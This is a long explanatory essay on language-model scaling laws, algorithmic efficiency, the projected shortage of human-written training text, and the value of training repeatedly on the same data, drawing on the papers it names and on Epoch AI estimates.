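The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07. The next one costs ten times as much and lowers it by 0.05. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 corresponds to choosing among 6.1. The formula predicts diminishing returns from the first row of the table onwards, so a developer who sees them in a new model has learned nothing new.

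According to the formula, a shortage of text would also limit how far adding parameters can reduce the loss. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the term for limited text stays at 0.163, and the loss cannot fall below 1.85 however many parameters the model has.

The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that their software had averaged errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

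The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) give losses of 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89 for the three rows. They also imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The corrected fit still shows diminishing returns, but its loss cannot fall below 1.82 (E), so no amount of compute would reach the 1.81 that the original fit predicts for a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

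The formula is therefore an unreliable guide to any ceiling. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse the further they go beyond the runs used for the fit, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that had smaller errors in most of its tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice to increase model size and training text together is more robust. E also limits only how well a model can predict human text. A model that reached this limit would have learned everything that helps to predict what people write, and would presumably be very capable.

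### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord thinks people have misread the well-known charts of how a model's loss falls as compute grows. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he points out that the line in Kaplan and colleagues' chart is straight only because each step along the axis multiplies the compute. On ordinary axes, the same data show extremely poor returns. The paradox is that models have still improved very fast. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is about a million.

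That figure makes the returns look worse than they are. Kaplan's law has no floor, so it implies that all of the loss could in principle disappear. Hoffmann's law does have a floor, and half of Chinchilla's loss, 0.97, would be far below it. Developers can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor, which halves with every fifty- to hundredfold increase in compute, depending on the constants used. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares an exponent of 0.057 for Kaplan's fit with 0.155 to 0.178 for Hoffmann's.

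A hundredfold increase is large, but developers have achieved such increases quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a pace at which a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. This resolves most of the paradox, because progress can be fast despite poor returns as long as inputs grow exponentially.

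Ord's argument is stronger as a warning about cost, because spending can't keep growing a hundredfold at a time. If a training run costs 100 million dollars, a run with 100 times as much computation would cost 10 billion, and another hundredfold increase would bring the cost to a trillion, unless computation gets cheaper or developers learn to use less of it.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. It is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model can solve hard problems. Suppose one token in a hundred does depend on that ability, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.022, less than a third of the drop from the first tenfold increase in the table. Chinchilla answered many more exam questions correctly than Gopher,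 although by the formula its loss was only about 3% lower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability directly, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models with one recipe at several sizes, so differences in score within a generation should mostly reflect compute. Across three generations, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on average, which is over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate rests on only twelve models and varied a good deal between generations.

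### Getting the same result with less compute

Developers can also improve their algorithms to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Researchers measure this progress by how much the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. If it falls to a third, a developer with the same hardware can train a model that would previously have needed three times as much compute.

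Estimates of how fast training methods are improving vary widely. An earlier study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023 estimated about threefold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold. They first estimated how much capability rises with compute in the Llama models, then attributed the remaining improvement of the best models to better methods. Their result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used in the first step. Using Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

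*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach it. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

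In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. A stronger objection is that the rates for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few unusual models can strongly affect the result.

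Scher and Ho also measured somewhat different things. Scher measured how quickly others can catch up with a result that somebody has already achieved. Followers can train a small model on the large one's output, and they know that the goal is reachable. A company at the frontier has neither advantage, so the lower estimates are more relevant to the debate about whether progress in the best models is slowing.

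Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It argues that new algorithms probably don't explain most of this gain. DeepSeek-V3 appeared about six years after GPT-2, so tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, but the two designs are not that different. Better training data may account for much of the improvement.

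Another part of the gains in efficiency may come from scale itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and at 2023 levels of compute the switch accounts for 72% of the measured gains in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small experiments. If it is right, some of what looks like a steady flow of inventions is the growing benefit of one old invention as training runs get larger, and slower growth in compute would reduce the gains in efficiency too.

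### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker's examples show how much training methods have improved. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. It trained on more text but, by the 6 × N × D rule, used only about a fifth of the compute. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Llama and 1.88 for Falcon, so Llama should have been the weaker model. But the formula describes one dataset and one set of methods, and Meta evidently had better data and methods.

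Hooker is therefore right that money spent on data and methods can improve a model more than money spent on size. The strongest objection is that she compares models from different dates and developers, which cannot show what would happen if Meta trained a larger model with the same recipe as its small one. Within each Llama generation, the larger models score higher.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep models small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising the loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model billions of times may prefer to train a smaller one for much longer, because each answer then costs less. Llama-3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A fall in the size of popular models can reflect this choice, so it does not necessarily mean that larger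 models have stopped improving.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI releases did more than any formula to convince people that progress from larger training runs was stalling. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not set benchmark records. A few months later OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for software developers.

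Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09, 0.49 above the original GPT-4. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute. Going by Ho and colleagues' average for the Llama models, that alone should have added about 0.39. So the larger training run seems to have added about as much as expected. The total gain is still disappointing, because two years of better methods should have added a good deal more.

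The likely explanation is that much of the progress in methods had been in training models to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do. OpenAI's o1 did, and it was already ahead at 2.28. GPT-4.5 was poor value for money next to o1, which is a fair argument against spending on pretraining alone but weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

The name GPT-5 led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it scored 2.65 on the same scale, more than a full point above GPT-4. But few people were still using the original GPT-4 by then, so people compared GPT-5 with o3. OpenAI had already made most of the improvement over GPT-4 in earlier releases, including o3, which came out less than four months before GPT-5 and scored 2.51.

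GPT-5 is also not evidence that larger training runs have stopped working, because OpenAI probably did not use a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and about a fifth as much as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well. GPT-5's lead of 0.56 over GPT-4.5 shows how much a company could gain from other methods.

The episode still gives sceptics some support. OpenAI could have trained a larger model but put its effort elsewhere, presumably because it expected more from each dollar. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) concluded that the growth of pretraining had stalled and that progress from compute would be slower than many expected, partly because it also found poor returns to reinforcement learning.

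### Returns to research

Companies invest in research as well as compute, and some people expect AI systems to take over the research and speed it up. Better systems would then design still better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on how much efficiency each unit of research adds. Epoch AI measures this with a number r. Doubling cumulative research multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research and its output rises in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. Published estimates of r include values above and below 1. Many assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, and a higher figure would raise r. But if efficiency gains depend on larger training runs, the estimates overstate the effect of research,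 and r is lower.

In an essay of September 2026, Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances which found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a company could not make them by thinking alone. In Forethought's mathematical treatment, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which a training run lasting months would prevent.

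Naam supports his case with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time when the task length is about 15 minutes. He reads the trend as flat because the estimate for July was similar to the one for the whole period from January. Benchmark scores would suggest that the task length for 80% success is about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra.

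The gap is striking, although Naam grants that the two kinds of task differ. The flat trend is less convincing, because a point at 80% depends mostly on the shortest tasks, where the models already did well and a few odd failures can hold the estimate down. The estimate can therefore stay flat while the rest of the curve rises. Researchers may also give the models harder tasks as they improve, which would hide progress on tasks of every length.

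Naam could be right about the loop without progress slowing. If each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, the later improvements shrink toward zero but together add 25% to the original gain. If each is a tenth as large as the last, they add about 11%. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

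## The data wall argument and the stock of human text

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, larger models can lower the loss only so far once a developer has no new text to add. The argument for a "data wall" is that developers will soon reach this point and that progress will stall as a result. It has five premises:

1. The stock of usable human text is finite and grows slowly.
2. The amount of text that developers want for training grows much faster.
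3. Training on the same text again soon stops helping.
4. Text written by models cannot replace human text.
5. Nothing else, such as reinforcement learning or better algorithms, can keep models improving.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. The first two show only that developers will eventually have used all the available text. Progress could continue after that if models still gain from training on the same text again, if they can generate good training text themselves, or if developers can improve them without more text. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

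Many people who warn about data do not hold all five premises. Ilya Sutskever's "peak data" argument, for example, rests only on the first two. The best-known evidence for those two comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) published a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised it under the same title. They think public human text could run short this decade, but expect developers to find a way around the shortage.

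### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many Google has in its index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how frequent each one is in a large collection of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

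Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The same researchers count about 75 billion distinct addresses in it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages and more than 100 trillion tokens, with three to five billion pages added each month. The higher page count presumably includes many repeat visits to the same address.

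The web seems to grow slowly. Google's index fluctuated over the past decade without a clear upward trend, which surprised Villalobos and colleagues because the number of internet users was rising. Between 2% and 16% of links break each year, so disappearing pages may offset much of the new material. Google may also be limiting the size of its index on purpose, or missing growth outside Western countries. The 2022 version of the study used several other methods and estimated that all text grows by about 7% a year. On either estimate, the first premise looks sound for public text.

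The amount of available text varies widely by language. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, though another survey puts its share of the web at 20%. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share held for usable text, Chinese would supply about 4 trillion of Epoch's 300 trillion tokens. A model answering in Chinese can use much of what it learned from English text, but that text doesn't contain what people have written only in Chinese.

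### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Before any filtering, the text in Google's index could total up to a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. A lot of this is advertising, duplicated text or lists of links, so Villalobos and colleagues reduced the total to the part good enough to train on.

They then raised the estimate again, because experiments had suggested that a model can train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much as from new text. This multiplied the effective stock by two to five. The final estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

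The 300 trillion figure therefore counts the same text several times, because developers would train on it repeatedly. Dividing by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. If repetition is worthless, only this distinct text adds to the stock, which would then be expected to run out one or two years sooner.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. First, they extended the trend in the size of training sets, which had grown about 2.4-fold a year, with a range from 1.9 to 3.0. Then they worked out how much text developers would want if they divided their compute efficiently between parameters and text. With 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter and token, the number of tokens D that suits a training compute of C is:

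D = √(20 × C / 6)

Demand for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, demand grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the historical trend. Combining the two projections gave a median date of 2028 for using the whole stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The arithmetic is easy to redo with other numbers. If training sets grow by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

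years = ln(stock ÷ current training set) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The table shows how long the largest training set would take to match the stock of human text, assuming it has 30 trillion tokens today. The two growth rates are the 2024 study's and 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly the minimum in the 2022 version.

| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
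| 100 trillion tokens | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.0 years | 8.6 years |

Counting from late 2026, the central estimate puts the date at 2029 at the faster rate and 2032 at the slower one. A tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years at the faster rate, so the forecast is not very sensitive to the count of web pages. New writing also makes little difference, since if the stock grew 7% a year, the two waits in the middle row would lengthen only to 2.9 and 6.8 years.

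### Overtraining

Developers often train models on far more text than these calculations assume. This practice, called overtraining, gives a model more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers usually do it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with enough computing power for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. If it overtrains fivefold, to 100 tokens per parameter, the model has about 450 billion parameters and needs 45 trillion tokens. Training takes the same amount of computation, and the smaller model has a slightly higher loss, but each answer takes less than half as much computation. Villalobos and colleagues modelled this choice and found that overtraining is more profitable when customers respond strongly to lower prices.

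At a given level of compute, the text required rises with the square root of the overtraining factor. Fivefold overtraining takes about 2.2 times as much text, which is roughly one year of growth in demand, so Villalobos and colleagues project that the stock would be fully used in 2027 instead of 2028. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much text and would have used the whole stock by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about a factor of ten and the 8-billion version by close to a hundred. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because those cost so much to train, so a factor of one hundred is probably too high for frontier models.

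A developer that is short of text can train a larger model than would otherwise be efficient. With the training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters could improve the model at most as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would if text were unlimited. Reaching that limit would take a hundred to a thousand times as much compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this approach could sustain three to six more years of ever slower progress before a plateau. These numbers are rough because they come from a formula extended far beyond the training runs used to fit it. But even if all five premises of the data wall argument were true, progress would slow gradually.

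### A forecast that expired

The 2022 version of the study was much more alarming. It predicted that high-quality language data would probably run out before 2026, and lower-quality text some time between 2030 and 2050. The forecast was widely repeated. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, came across it in Stanford's AI Index as a warning that good text would probably run out within the year.

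In 2022 the researchers had estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. They assumed that good training data had to be a roughly even mix of web text and carefully produced material such as books and scientific papers, so the supply of books and papers limited the total. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated supply.

Two findings had made the estimate out of date. Carefully filtered web text was found to outperform curated material in some cases, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Results on repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. Together they raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the difference between the two versions.

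Hardly any of this was new writing. Researchers had changed their minds about which text was worth using, and they could do so again. But one failed forecast doesn't show that the next will fail, and the period it covers, 2026 to 2032, has only just begun. The software company SAP writes that Epoch has since moved the start of that period from 2026 to 2028, but Epoch's own page on the study still gives 2026. Villalobos told SAP that the date might move further into the future, since some small but very good sources, such as digitised library documents, remained unused.

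### Training sets that developers have disclosed

The second premise is hard to check for the newest models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish how much text several of their largest models train on. In the 2024 study, the largest disclosed training sets were Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and the 12 trillion of DBRX, a model from Databricks. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were already undisclosed, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for them from estimates of their compute.

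If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest would have reached about 130 trillion by October 2026. Stanford's AI Index reports tens of trillions. If that is right, growth in demand for text has slowed, and the stock will last longer than the forecast implied.

The slower growth could still reflect scarcity, if developers wanted more good text and could not get it, or they may have preferred to spend on something else. GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, which fits the second explanation better. Either way, the premise that demand will keep growing much faster than supply is less certain than the premise that supply is finite, because developers use more text only as long as it improves their models more than other spending would.

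### Public text that developers may not use

The 300 trillion tokens include public text whose owners don't want AI companies to have it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay out, but crawlers can ignore the request. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, found that about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, had become off limits within a year. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was about 28%. News publishers are prominent among the owners tightening access. Developers who respect these requests therefore lose more in quality and freshness than in quantity, although copies made before the restrictions still exist.

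If courts or legislators stopped developers from training on copyrighted text without permission, the usable stock could shrink by far more than any error in counting web pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points out that most legal systems protect much of the text on the web, and that developers routinely train on it anyway. The project gathered 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. At about four characters per token, this is roughly 2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of Epoch's estimate of the stock. A developer that limited itself to such text would already have hit the data wall.

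### Private text, images and video

Much writing is not public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. Training on all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. In practice developers could use much less, because people wrote these messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and competing companies control them. The average message is also probably less useful for training than the average web page.

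Pictures and video add a similar amount. The study assumes that an image, or a second of video, carries about as much information as 30 tokens of text. Ten years of photographs would then hold a few hundred trillion tokens, and the video on the web about a quadrillion. The figure of 30 is a compromise, since estimates range from three to several hundred. It is also unclear how much training on holiday videos would help a model write a program or a legal argument. Still, cameras could produce far more video than the web now holds, because recording takes less of people's time than writing.

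### Licences, second-hand books and paid experts

By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google were signing deals to pay for news and for posts from the discussion site Reddit (Fortune, 2024). These deals give developers fresh material and legal certainty, but only a small amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the stock.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, which contain 242 billion tokens. That is an average of about 250,000 tokens per book, so a training set of 30 trillion tokens would require more than 120 million such books.

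Court filings show that Anthropic nevertheless bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed what was left. It had also used pirated copies. Mint's *AI’s need for content has put rare-book dealers in a bind* reports that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books, and that a federal judge ruled in 2025 that its use of the books it had bought was fair use. The ruling gave developers in the United States a reason to buy books and scan them.

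In 2026, second-hand booksellers around the world began to receive large orders for unrelated and often obscure titles. A Brooklyn dealer, whose sales included a volume on home oxygen treatment in Italy, roughly doubled his revenue. Many sellers suspect that AI companies are behind the orders, but Digital Trends' *AI companies may be gobbling up old books* notes that there is no proof for most of them. ISBNdb, a book-data company that had advertised book sourcing for AI datasets, says it never launched the service and never bought or scanned a book for AI training. The orders are therefore weak evidence about what developers need. Even if AI companies are the buyers, this would show that good text is scarce enough to be worth paying for, but not that they are close to running out. Old books are also attractive because they were written before AI-generated text was common.

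Paying people to write new text in bulk would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, less than a third of the stock of human text, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers pay people to demonstrate skills that are missing from the existing data. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought calls this a shortage of coverage and distinguishes it from shortages of quantity and quality. The web contains many finished financial models but few step-by-step records of how somebody built one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations, and the data company Scale AI has moved from crowd workers towards credentialed experts. A few thousand good demonstrations can teach a model something that another trillion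 tokens of web text would not. Developers could therefore be very short of data for a particular job even while most of the web remains unused.

### What developers say about the shortage

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, made the boldest statement from the head of an AI company. In a January 2025 livestream, he said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. This cannot be literally true, because private archives, most company records and many printed books were not available for training. He may have meant that xAI had used nearly all the public text it considered good enough, which is plausible but hard to check.

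Villalobos told SAP that OpenAI researchers had described a shortage of fresh data as a problem in developing GPT-4.5 during a podcast. According to Staunstrup (2026), in *AI-bolag misstänks köpa upp gamla böcker*, Anthropic says it trains Claude on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself. Public human text is therefore no longer its only source, but this description doesn't show how much data comes from each.

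A shortage of text can hold back pretraining without holding back the finished model, so METR's tentative view that data would not seriously hold Anthropic back over the next year is compatible with the OpenAI researchers' view. Forethought thinks limited data was already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs in 2025, and that progress would have been faster with more good text. It credits new techniques, above all reinforcement learning, with keeping the overall pace up.

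## Training repeatedly on the same text

The third premise of the data wall argument is that training repeatedly on the same text soon stops helping. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock, 300 trillion tokens, already includes some benefit from repetition. If developers could benefit more from repetition than Epoch assumed, the stock would be larger.

A second pass helps because each batch changes the parameters only slightly, so the model can learn patterns it missed the first time. But every text also contains details that don't help predict other texts, such as a misspelt name or the order of items in a particular list. After enough passes, a model with many parameters starts to memorise these details. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on new text levels off and then rises. Researchers call this overfitting and detect it by measuring the loss on text they kept out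 of training.

### A formula for the value of repetition

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements, which they first released in 2023. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, up to four passes over a dataset gave almost the same loss as a single pass over a correspondingly larger one. To describe their results, they replaced the number of training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with a smaller, "effective" number:

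effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fitted value of R* is about 15.4. For four passes, R is 3, so the effective number of tokens is U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))), or about 3.7 U.

| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the distinct text | Added by one more pass |
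|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Four passes over a trillion distinct tokens would be worth 3.7 trillion new tokens instead of 4 trillion. By Hoffmann's formula, that difference changes the loss by only about 0.002, which explains why four passes became a popular rule of thumb. The limit of 16.4 is also high enough to make 60 trillion distinct tokens worth nearly a quadrillion new ones.

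Later work has revised this formula, mainly because its effective number of tokens never falls with more repetition. This wrongly implies that a developer with spare compute could keep repeating the data and at worst waste money.

### When extra passes do harm

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million parameters on just 200 million tokens and found that the loss eventually rose with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but they left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting their formula. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

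Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full and then add a penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are Hoffmann's, N is the number of parameters, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so doubling the model's size doubles the penalty and doubling the amount of distinct text halves it. The researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. A more flexible version fits better, and in it each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

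The penalty changes which model size and number of passes are best for a fixed amount of text. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and trained the model that each of three formulas predicted would be best. Hoffmann's formula, with every repeat counted as new text, predicted 700 million parameters and ten passes. Muennighoff's predicted 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new formula predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The 2.2-billion-parameter model did best. Its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 19.3 and 20.4 for the other two.

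Larger models do not always need fewer passes over their training text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, about four passes over web text were best at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models suffer more from repetition, and much of the disagreement came from differences in what they held fixed.

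The spacing of the repeats also matters. Repeating each chunk of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it. By Chai and Xiong's fit, four well-spaced passes at 20 training tokens per parameter raise the loss by only about 0.01. Code can also be repeated fewer times than prose before performance suffers. After 16 passes, a small model trained on code was well past its best performance, while one trained on books had not yet begun to get worse.

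### Weight decay and ensembles

Developers can counter overfitting with regularisation, which means methods that discourage a model from memorising. The most common is weight decay, in which the software shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero after every update. A parameter then stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern that occurs in thousands of documents can do that more easily than a typo in one of them.

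Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were fixed and compute were unlimited. Trained on 200 million tokens with the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes. With a weight decay of 3.2, about thirty times higher, the larger model did better. It matched the loss the usual method would have reached with 2.09 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

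Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions (ensembling). The models start from different random parameters and train on the data in a different order, so they learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

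Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every model in it has to process every token. The researchers therefore used an ensemble of eight small models to generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original, a procedure called distillation. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run.

They also tested these methods on mathematics, using an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies trained further on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is probably an overestimate. They had tuned the training settings for the small dataset but used another team's settings for the large one, and reducing the batch size alone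 had raised the score on the small dataset by almost four points.

### Do diffusion models get more from the same text?

A diffusion language model is trained on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from those that remain on either side. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets new prediction problems from the same text. Two studies from 2025, by Ni and colleagues and by Prabhudesai and colleagues, reported that diffusion models reach a lower loss than ordinary left-to-right models when text is scarce and both can train on it many times.

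In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result and found a likely explanation. Both earlier studies used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is too weak for ordinary models trained so many times on the same data. The table shows the losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens.

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
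|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The results were similar at two other sizes. The ordinary model had a slightly lower loss, but this doesn't prove that it is better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that diffusion models have a large advantage when text is scarce.

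Hiding tokens may still be useful on its own. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each text twice at every step, once intact and once with some of the input tokens hidden. This makes it harder for the model to rely on an accidental detail, since the detail is sometimes missing. The method lowered the loss at every size they tried, even when they already used strong weight decay, and they estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. It roughly doubles the compute for each step.

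Chai and Xiong tested a similar trick, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. It lowered the loss considerably at 16 passes but raised it at four or fewer. Varying the text seems to help only once a model has begun to memorise it.

### When only some of the text is scarce

Most of these experiments repeat the whole dataset. But a developer may have plenty of English web pages and little Swahili or advanced mathematics, and would want to repeat only the scarce material. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in over 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments they limited the German text to between 50 million and a billion tokens and mixed it with enough English that none of the English had to be repeated.

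The best number of repetitions for the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The steady supply of new English text regularises the model, because its parameters must keep working for text it has not seen. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss on German than smaller ones.

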